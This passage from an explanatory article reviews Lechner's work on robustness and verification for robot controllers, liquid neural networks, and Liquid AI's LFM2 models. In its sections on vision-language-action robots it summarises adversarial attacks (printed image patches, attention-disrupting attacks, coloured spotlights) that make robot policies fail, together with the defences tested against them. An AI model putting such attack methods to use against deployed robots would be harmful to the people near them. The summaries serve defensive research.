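| Gesture model | Training | Clean test accuracy | Robust accuracy, radius 8 |
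|---|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformer | Standard | 94.1% | 0.8% |
| Large vision transformer | Standard | 85.9% | 20.8% |
| Large vision transformer | Adversarial, with weight perturbation | 88.9% | 89.7% |

Lechner and colleagues concluded that the loss of clean accuracy still outweighed the gain in robustness "by an order of magnitude", but their best gesture model doesn't fit that description. Its robust accuracy was 89 points higher than the best standard model's, and its clean accuracy was 5 points lower. It was also better on both measures than the same large transformer under standard training. Without an attack, however, its error rate was nearly twice that of the best standard model (11.1% against 5.9%). Its robust accuracy may also be overstated, since it was measured with a single type of gradient attack.

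Robust accuracy can also mislead in the other direction. Several of the larger convolutional networks had about 44% robust accuracy and 42% clean accuracy, close to the share of "idle" pictures in the data. They had probably learned to predict "idle" for every picture, so attacks could not change their predictions.

In the LiDAR task, no certified configuration averaged 80% validation accuracy, the level the team considered necessary for acceptable driving. The best averaged 78.7% at safety level 1, while standard training reached 85.7%. The 80% threshold is approximate. It came from the 2021 robot, where the network with 84.7% accuracy passed every scenario and the one with 76.8% passed five. The best configuration's five runs also had a standard deviation of 3.4 points, so at least one of them must have been above 80%. Certified configurations came close to the threshold at levels 1 and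 2, but at level 3 the best average was 53.9%.

The retest did not run the gesture or LiDAR models on the robot again, so for two of its three tasks it relied on plain accuracy, which Lechner had said was a poor guide to how a robot behaves.

### Robot policies since 2025

Robotics has since moved towards vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. Attackers have shifted from faint changes across a whole image to patches they can print and place in the scene. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) introduced one such attack, along with a defence that retrains only the part of the model that processes images, so that it represents clean and attacked images similarly.

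Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, tested this defence on three models in simulation and found that it reduced task completion only slightly. The table gives the share of tasks completed before adversarial training, then after it.

| Model and task set | Without attack | Under patch attack |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, Goal | 97.2% → 96.4% | 22.2% → 96.2% |
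| OpenVLA-OFT, Long | 93.2% → 92.6% | 10.0% → 85.2% |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 79.2% → 77.2% | 0.0% → 60.4% |
| OpenVLA, Long | 53.8% → 51.0% | 0.0% → 27.6% |
| π₀, Goal | 93.8% → 92.2% | 49.6% → 89.4% |
| π₀, Long | 81.0% → 78.6% | 32.8% → 72.6% |

These results come from whole tasks run in a closed loop, the kind of measurement Lechner had asked for. Losing at most three points of clean performance to gain between 28 and 75 under attack is a good trade for any robot that could realistically face an attacker. The 2021 judgment that adversarial training is not ready for robots therefore no longer holds as a general rule.

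However, the defense protects against a narrower range of attacks than the table suggests. When Zhang and colleagues designed new patches against the defended OpenVLA-OFT models, success fell from 96.2% to 85.4% on Goal and from 85.2% to 43.8% on Long. Under a different attack, which disrupts the model's attention, the defended OpenVLA had a success rate of 2.8% on Goal. Another training method, aimed at that kind of attack, raised this to 73.0%, again with almost no loss of performance when there was no attack.

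They also tested real robot arms, with 100 trials for each task and condition. A printed patch cut average success from 68.0% to 20.3%, and adversarial training brought it back to 48.5%. They didn't report how the defended arms did without a patch, so the results don't show whether the training reduced normal performance. The 2021 study had measured that effect on a physical robot, but not how much the training improved robustness.

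Another experiment on a real arm did measure both, and found the kind of damage Lechner had warned about. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) attacked robot policies with a coloured spotlight, which cut the success rate of one model, SmolVLA, to zero in simulation. The obvious defence, training on images with randomly altered colours, seemed to solve the problem in simulation with little loss of performance. They then tested it on a real arm that had to pick up either a red or a blue ball. Without any attack, the defended model succeeded in 48.8% of trials, compared with 78.8% for the undefended one. In nine out of ten of its failures, the defended model grasped the ball of the wrong colour.

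In Lechner's terms, this is a conditional error, because the model had learned to ignore colour, which does harm only when a task depends on it. The training method caused this error. Shifting the hue of a red ball while still calling it red gives the network contradictory labels, which the 2021 theorem explicitly rules out. When Watanabe and colleagues kept hue fixed and varied only saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness, success rose to 95.0% without the attack and 88.8% with it. The same change helped a second model, π₀.₅, much less, giving 51.3% without the attack and 55.0% with it. They also sampled the lighting changes at random instead of searching for the worst one, so this was a mild form of adversarial training.

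Adversarial training is also well established for robots that don't rely on cameras. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists many such methods for robot control, most of them tested in the MuJoCo physics simulator. The attack is often a physical disturbance. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (2024), a four-legged robot had trained only with pushes from roughly the front and back. A learned attacker made it fall by pushing it to the left, and after the robot had been retrained, a second attacker made it fall by pushing it to the right. Adversarial training probably conflicts less with ordinary performance here, because walking robots sometimes get pushed in normal use.

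### Guarantees for a whole run

Even a perfect LiDAR certificate covers only one decision at a time, so a series of individually permitted moves can still end badly. Lechner also worked with Žikelić, Krishnendu Chatterjee and Henzinger on proofs that cover all of a system's future behavior.

Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021), in *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks*, studied controllers that draw their weights at random from learned distributions. With the usual bell-shaped distributions, almost any action has some tiny chance of occurring, so such a controller is normally unsafe. The method rejects weights too far from their average and then looks for a set of states with three properties:

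- It contains every starting state.
- It contains no unsafe state.
- No permitted choice of weights can take the system out of it in one step.

A system that starts inside such a set stays there forever. A second network learns the set, and an exact solver checks the three properties. If the solver finds a counterexample, the second network trains on it and the process repeats. The method worked on three small problems, including a pendulum and a collision-avoidance task, each with two or three state variables.

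In that work only the controller is random. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021), in *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales*, dealt with random disturbances from outside. They train a network V that gives each state a non-negative number, and prove that outside a target region this number falls on average by at least a fixed amount d at every step:

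$$\mathbb{E}\big[V(x_{t+1})\big]\le V(x_t)-d$$

The system then reaches the target region with probability 1, in at most V(x₀)/d steps on average. If V starts at 10 and d is 0.5, the average is at most 20 steps, and the chance of needing 200 or more is at most 10%. The system also stays there, because the method assumes that the system cannot leave the region once it has entered.

The verifier proves the inequality by checking a slightly stricter version at the points of a grid. It covers the gaps between points using limits on how fast the functions can change. The grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At 100 points per variable, a grid for two variables has 10,000 points and a grid for six has a trillion. Lechner and colleagues tested two systems with two variables each. Both methods also require an exact mathematical description of how the system moves, and nobody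 has one for what a camera will see on a street.

Newer defences for camera-driven robots use neither such a description nor adversarial training. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) describes one that compares the camera image with the robot's joint readings. In *CertVLA*, Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026) provide a guarantee for a whole run by covering parts of the image with masks. The masks are placed so that at least one hides the patch wherever it is. The robot computes an action with one mask, then repeats this with every possible second mask added. If all the results roughly agree, the action is close to one computed with the patch hidden. A run is certified only if every decision in it passes this test.

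The guarantee holds for any patch that fits inside a square of a fixed size, whatever is printed on it. Providing it takes a lot of computation, since ten masks could require up to 110 computations for a single decision. The guarantee is only that the robot acts much as it would have with the patch covered, so the robot succeeds only if it could have done the task with part of its view blocked.

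## Liquid neural networks as small, inspectable controllers

Proofs about controllers that steer from camera images are still very limited. Lechner has also worked on gaining confidence in such controllers by making the part that decides small enough for a person to examine every neuron. This work is as much Ramin Hasani's as Lechner's. The two contributed equally to the paper that introduced the type of neuron these controllers use, and their driving study came out of Hasani's doctorate. In *Interpretable Recurrent Neural Networks in Continuous-time Control Environments*, Hasani (2020) thanks Lechner for "thousands of hours of research collaborations".

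### How a liquid neuron works

A recurrent network keeps an internal state from one input to the next, so it can take earlier camera frames into account. In a continuous-time recurrent network, a differential equation describes how each neuron's state x changes. The older equation is dx/dt = −x/τ + f. The first term pulls the state back towards zero at a speed set by τ, the time constant. The second, f, is a small neural network that pushes the state up or down depending on the input and on the current state. Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2020), in *Liquid Time-constant Networks*, changed the equation to

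$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-\left(\frac{1}{\tau}+f\right)x+fA$$

where A is a learned constant. Because f now also multiplies x, the input affects how fast the neuron responds as well as where it settles. While f stays constant, the effective time constant is τ/(1 + τf) and the resting level is τfA/(1 + τf). With τ = A = 1:

- f = 1 gives a time constant of 0.5 and a resting level of 0.5.
- f = 4 gives a time constant of 0.2 and a resting level of 0.8.

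The stronger signal moves the neuron to a higher level and gets it there two and a half times as fast. In the older equation, f = 4 would raise the resting level to 4 but leave the time constant at 1. The network is called "liquid" because its time constant changes with the signal.

The form of the equation is loosely based on the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. These neurons mostly change voltage smoothly instead of firing in spikes. A corresponds to the voltage towards which a synapse pulls the cell.

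A computer has to solve the equation in small time steps, and the simplest method can go badly wrong. With f = 4 and a step of one time unit, it takes x from 0 to 4 and then to −12. Hasani and Lechner's team used a different update:

$$x_{\text{new}}=\frac{x+\Delta t\,fA}{1+\Delta t\,(1/\tau+f)}$$

This takes x from 0 to 0.67 and then 0.78, approaching the correct 0.8. The repeated steps still make the network slow. A later version, the closed-form continuous-time network (CfC), blends two learned outputs, and f controls how quickly the blend shifts from one to the other as time passes. According to *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* (2026), a CfC matches the original's accuracy with much less computation because it needs no solver.

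### Driving with 19 neurons

A neural circuit policy arranges liquid neurons in four sparsely connected layers: sensory neurons, interneurons, command neurons and motor neurons. In *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (2020), Lechner, Hasani and colleagues used one to keep a car in its lane. A convolutional network reduces each camera image to 32 numbers, and 19 control neurons with 253 synapses turn those numbers into a steering command. Connecting all 32 numbers and all 19 neurons to every control neuron would take 969 connections, so about three quarters of the possible connections are missing.

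Lechner said in ISTA's press release *New Deep Learning Models* (2020) that the whole system had 75,000 trainable parameters. Synced (2020) reported that this was 63 times smaller than the purely convolutional network in the comparison, which would put that network at about 4.7 million. Nearly all of the 75,000 must be in the convolutional part, because the 253 synapses would account for only about 2,500 even at ten parameters each.

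The team first tested the networks on recordings of people driving on public roads around Boston, then let them steer a real car on a private track. On the track, the team compared them with the convolutional network, an older continuous-time recurrent network and an LSTM, a widely used recurrent network that controls its memory with learned gates.

The track's roads were narrower than public ones and had no lane markings. No network trained on the public-road recordings drove well there, so the team retrained them all on recordings from the track. According to the paper's abstract, the small network has "superior generalizability", but it did not generalize well from public roads to the track.

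The team then added random noise to the camera images, with a variance of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, and counted crashes. The LSTM had done best on the recordings but failed to drive properly with the noise. This fits Lechner's later argument that accuracy on held-out data poorly predicts how a robot behaves in a closed loop.

Lechner told ISTA that the noise was "an insurmountable problem" for the other networks and the small network's resistance was "a direct consequence of the novel neural model and the architecture". A comparison with an LSTM can't establish the cause, because the two networks differ in neuron type, wiring and size.

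### The drone flights

In *Robust flight navigation out of distribution with liquid neural networks*, Chahine, Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2023) tested whether liquid networks still work in places that look nothing like the training data. A human pilot flew a drone towards targets in a wood in summer, autumn and winter, and six types of network learned to copy the pilot from the camera images alone. All six used the same convolutional front-end design, and an automated search tuned each one's settings.

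In the main test the drone started about 10 metres from a red camping chair. It had to get within 2 metres and keep the chair centred for 10 seconds. Each network made 40 attempts in each of four places. The last was a brick patio with other chairs as decoys, some of them red.

| Network | Training wood | Another part of the wood | Campus lawn | Brick patio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CfC (liquid) | 85% | 95% | 90% | 67.5% |
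| Neural circuit policy (liquid) | 100% | 95% | 57.5% | 52.5% |
| LSTM | 82.5% | 92.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| ODE-RNN | 62.5% | 82.5% | 17.5% | 25% |
| GRU-ODE | 50% | 17.5% | 32.5% | 17.5% |
| Temporal convolutional network | 7.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The CfC clearly performed best away from the wood. In another test, the drone started 20 metres away, twice the training distance. The CfC succeeded in nine of ten flights, the neural circuit policy in five and the LSTM in none. On a course with three target chairs and several decoys, the CfC completed 14 of 20 runs and the LSTM six.

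The team goes further in the paper's abstract and calls this level of robustness "exclusive to liquid networks". The lawn results contradict that for the neural circuit policy, the design from the driving study, which succeeded 23 times to the LSTM's 25. The CfC's lead over the LSTM is too large to explain by chance variation between flights (36 successes to 25 on the lawn, 27 to 11 on the patio). However, the team appears to have flown only one trained network of each type. Retraining the same design from a different random start can produce a network that behaves differently, and more flights with the same network don't measure that variation.

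Chahine and colleagues attribute the result to causality. They point out that the liquid equation has the form of a dynamic causal model, a tool from brain imaging in which inputs can change how strongly one part of a system affects another. They argue that this lets the network learn what the task depends on and ignore the background. But the mathematics only shows what the equation can represent, and a network of this form can still learn the wrong cause from its data. The neural circuit policy has this form and failed in almost half of its patio flights.

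In MIT EECS's *Drones navigate unseen environments with liquid neural networks*, Alessio Lomuscio of Imperial College London called the performance remarkable, but his hopes for the method depended on other experiments confirming the results. Hasani's thesis lists Lomuscio as a collaborator, so he was not a complete outsider. *Gaussian Splatting to Real World Flight Navigation Transfer with Liquid Networks*, by Quach, Chahine and colleagues, comes closest to confirming the results so far. They trained liquid networks in a photorealistic simulation of an indoor space, then flew a real drone outdoors through a series of targets. However, four of the five authors had also worked on the 2023 study, and no independent team appears to have repeated the flights.

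### What the neurons can explain

Hasani told ISTA that "the role of every single cell at any driving decision can be identified", and that this is impossible in larger networks. The idea goes back to *Neuronal Circuit Policies* (2018), in which Lechner, Hasani and Radu Grosu trained a circuit copied from the worm to balance a pendulum. One group of neurons kept the pendulum from falling to the left, and another kept it from falling to the right. These roles explain the controller's behavior because the circuit's inputs describe the pendulum itself. A person can trace how a leaning pendulum activates certain neurons, which then produce the push that corrects it.

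In the car, the 19 neurons receive 32 numbers that the convolutional network has learned to compute, and nobody chose what those numbers mean. Alexander Amini, another co-author, told ISTA that the convolutional network determines which parts of the picture are important. Suppose one of the 32 features responded to the shadow along the roadside instead of the roadside. The label "turns left when the road bends left" might still fit a control neuron on every recorded drive, but the car would steer wrongly on a cloudy day. The labels describe how the controller uses its features, but most of what could go wrong is in the convolutional network, which has about 97% of the parameters.

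The team did examine the convolutional part, using saliency maps, which highlight the areas of a picture that most affect the network's features. In the driving study, the small network's maps mainly highlighted the roadside and the horizon, the areas a person would want it to use. The team also measured how much the maps changed as the noise increased. Saliency maps are useful for catching gross errors, such as a network that relies on the trees, but they don't show what information the network extracts from the highlighted areas, so they can mislead. In some flights in the drone study, the LSTM's map highlighted the correct chair while the drone flew away from it or towards a decoy.

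The team also plotted each control neuron's activity and time constant along the route, and used principal component analysis to see how few patterns could account for the activity of the whole group. Both analyses show that the small network's internal activity is simple, but neither tests whether a neuron's label is right. A stronger test would be to switch off the neuron labelled "left turns" and check whether only left turns get worse. Hasani's thesis describes removing neurons in this way to study other recurrent networks.

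A neuron in a small network doesn't necessarily have a clear label either, since it can take part in several manoeuvres. *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) hypothesises that a policy is easier to interpret when each neuron captures a single type of learned strategy. A later version by Wang, Xiao and colleagues, including Hasani and Rus, *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, uses decision trees to measure this. That measurement is a better basis for comparing designs than the number of neurons.

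### Random noise and deliberate attacks

Resistance to random noise reveals very little about resistance to an attacker. Suppose an image has d values and each affects the steering equally, by an amount s per unit of change. If random noise with a standard deviation of σ hits every value, most of the effects cancel out and the steering typically shifts by

$$\sigma s\sqrt{d}$$

An attacker chooses the direction of each change so that all the effects add up. With an attack radius of ε, the shift is

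$$\varepsilon s d$$

For changes of the same size, the attack is therefore √d times as strong. The drone's images have 144 × 256 pixels with three colour values each, so d is 110,592 and √d is about 333. The team trained its drone networks with noise of standard deviation 0.05, on what appears to be a scale from 0 to 1. In this simple model, an attack with a radius of 0.00015 would have the same effect. That radius is about 1/26 of one step on a 0-to-255 brightness scale. A real network isn't equally sensitive to every pixel and doesn't respond linearly, so the true ratio will differ, but it is usually large.

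Liquid neurons may also resist noise well for a reason that doesn't apply to attacks. In *Intelligence on the Edge*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Hasani said that they act as a low-pass filter on their input, smoothing out rapid changes. If a neuron averages over nine frames, noise that is independent in each frame shrinks to a third. An attack such as a printed patch in the scene looks much the same in every frame, so averaging leaves it intact.

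Hasani and colleagues proved that a neuron's time constant and state each stay within a fixed range, however large the input. With A = 1, for example, the state stays between 0 and 1. These bounds keep the output from growing without limit, but they don't guarantee safety. The range of a steering command includes both hard left and hard right, so an attacker could still cause a crash.

The drone study didn't test deliberate attacks on the image. Its "adversaries" were decoys such as extra chairs, and its image tests changed noise, brightness, contrast and colour saturation. Making a controller small enough to inspect may make it easier to attack. Chahine and colleagues cite a theoretical result suggesting that worst-case robustness requires a network with at least n × d parameters, where n is the number of training examples and d the number of values in each. For 10,000 images of the size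 the drone used, that would be 1.1 billion parameters. Lechner's own retest is consistent with this result, since larger models did better with adversarial training. But the theoretical result is general and doesn't rule out a robust small network for a particular task.

### What Liquid AI builds now

Liquid AI's current products are language, image and speech models, and the design the company has documented keeps very little of the liquid neuron. Its *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), which gives Lechner's address for correspondence, describes models with 350 million to 8.3 billion parameters. To choose the design, the company ran an automated search over many kinds of layer, including CfCs and another liquid design. It measured speed and memory use on a phone and a laptop, and quality on more than 50 internal evaluations.

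For every size, the search settled on a mixture of short convolutions and a few attention layers. Attention, the central operation in most language models, lets each word draw on any earlier word. The 1.2-billion-parameter model has ten convolution layers and six attention layers. Adding more elaborate sequence layers didn't improve overall quality and usually made the models slower or larger. Each convolution layer computes

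$$(B,\,C,\,\tilde h)=\mathrm{Linear}(h),\qquad o=\mathrm{Linear}_{\text{out}}\big(C\odot \mathrm{Conv}_3(B\odot\tilde h)\big)$$

Here h is the layer's input, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and Conv₃ mixes three neighbouring positions in the text. B and C are gates that the layer calculates from its input, and a gate entry near zero blocks the signal it multiplies. The layer has no differential equation or time constant.

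On the podcast, Hasani said that this double-gated convolution was the only thing that remained in LFM2 after the search. He presented the gating as the surviving liquid idea because the input still changes how the layer processes it. That description is fair, but input-dependent gating isn't specific to liquid networks. LSTMs, which the liquid designs were supposed to improve on, have used it since the 1990s.

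The interpretability evidence doesn't apply to the LFM2 models. Even the smallest has 16 layers that each pass on 1,024 numbers per token, so nobody can name the role of each number as the team did for 19 neurons. The driving and drone results don't apply either, because they came from different networks doing different tasks. Hasani argued on the podcast that specialized structure helps small networks, while very large ones work best with as little structure as possible.

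Liquid AI also ships quantized versions of its models, and it ran its published phone and laptop speed tests in a 4-bit format. Lechner's earlier work showed that quantization can invalidate a robustness proof, but no such proof exists for models like these. The practical concern for LFM2 is therefore whether anyone has tested the quantized version that people will run.

### Safety testing and public statements

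The LFM2 report includes some safety testing. Liquid AI evaluated its speech model on VoiceBench, which covers refusals of adversarial prompts along with general conversation and instruction following, but this tests one kind of safety behaviour in one model. The report's discussion of limitations covers hardware, the limited knowledge of small models, images and audio, and weaker performance in some languages, but not misuse or harmful answers. These risks matter more as the models spread. According to The Cognitive Revolution, people download them more than a million times a week, and Mercedes-Benz has agreed to use one for the voice assistant in its cars.

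The company's statements about safety are general. According to a Forbes video description, its founding mission is to build systems that are "capable, efficient, highly aligned, and trustworthy". On its website, Liquid AI calls for systems that keep adapting to individual users and "improve safely after they ship". This would make assurance harder, because a test or proof applies to the network as it was at the time, and further learning changes the network. The original liquid networks don't have this problem because, as Hasani explained on the podcast, their response adapts to the input but their parameters stay fixed after training.

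Lechner's clearest statement on safety is in the abstract of his thesis, where he wrote that before anyone uses deep learning for safety-critical tasks, it is "vital to provide guarantees" about how the networks behave. He proposed formal verification as the way to get them. He does not appear to have taken a public position on AI regulation or on the wider risks of advanced AI.
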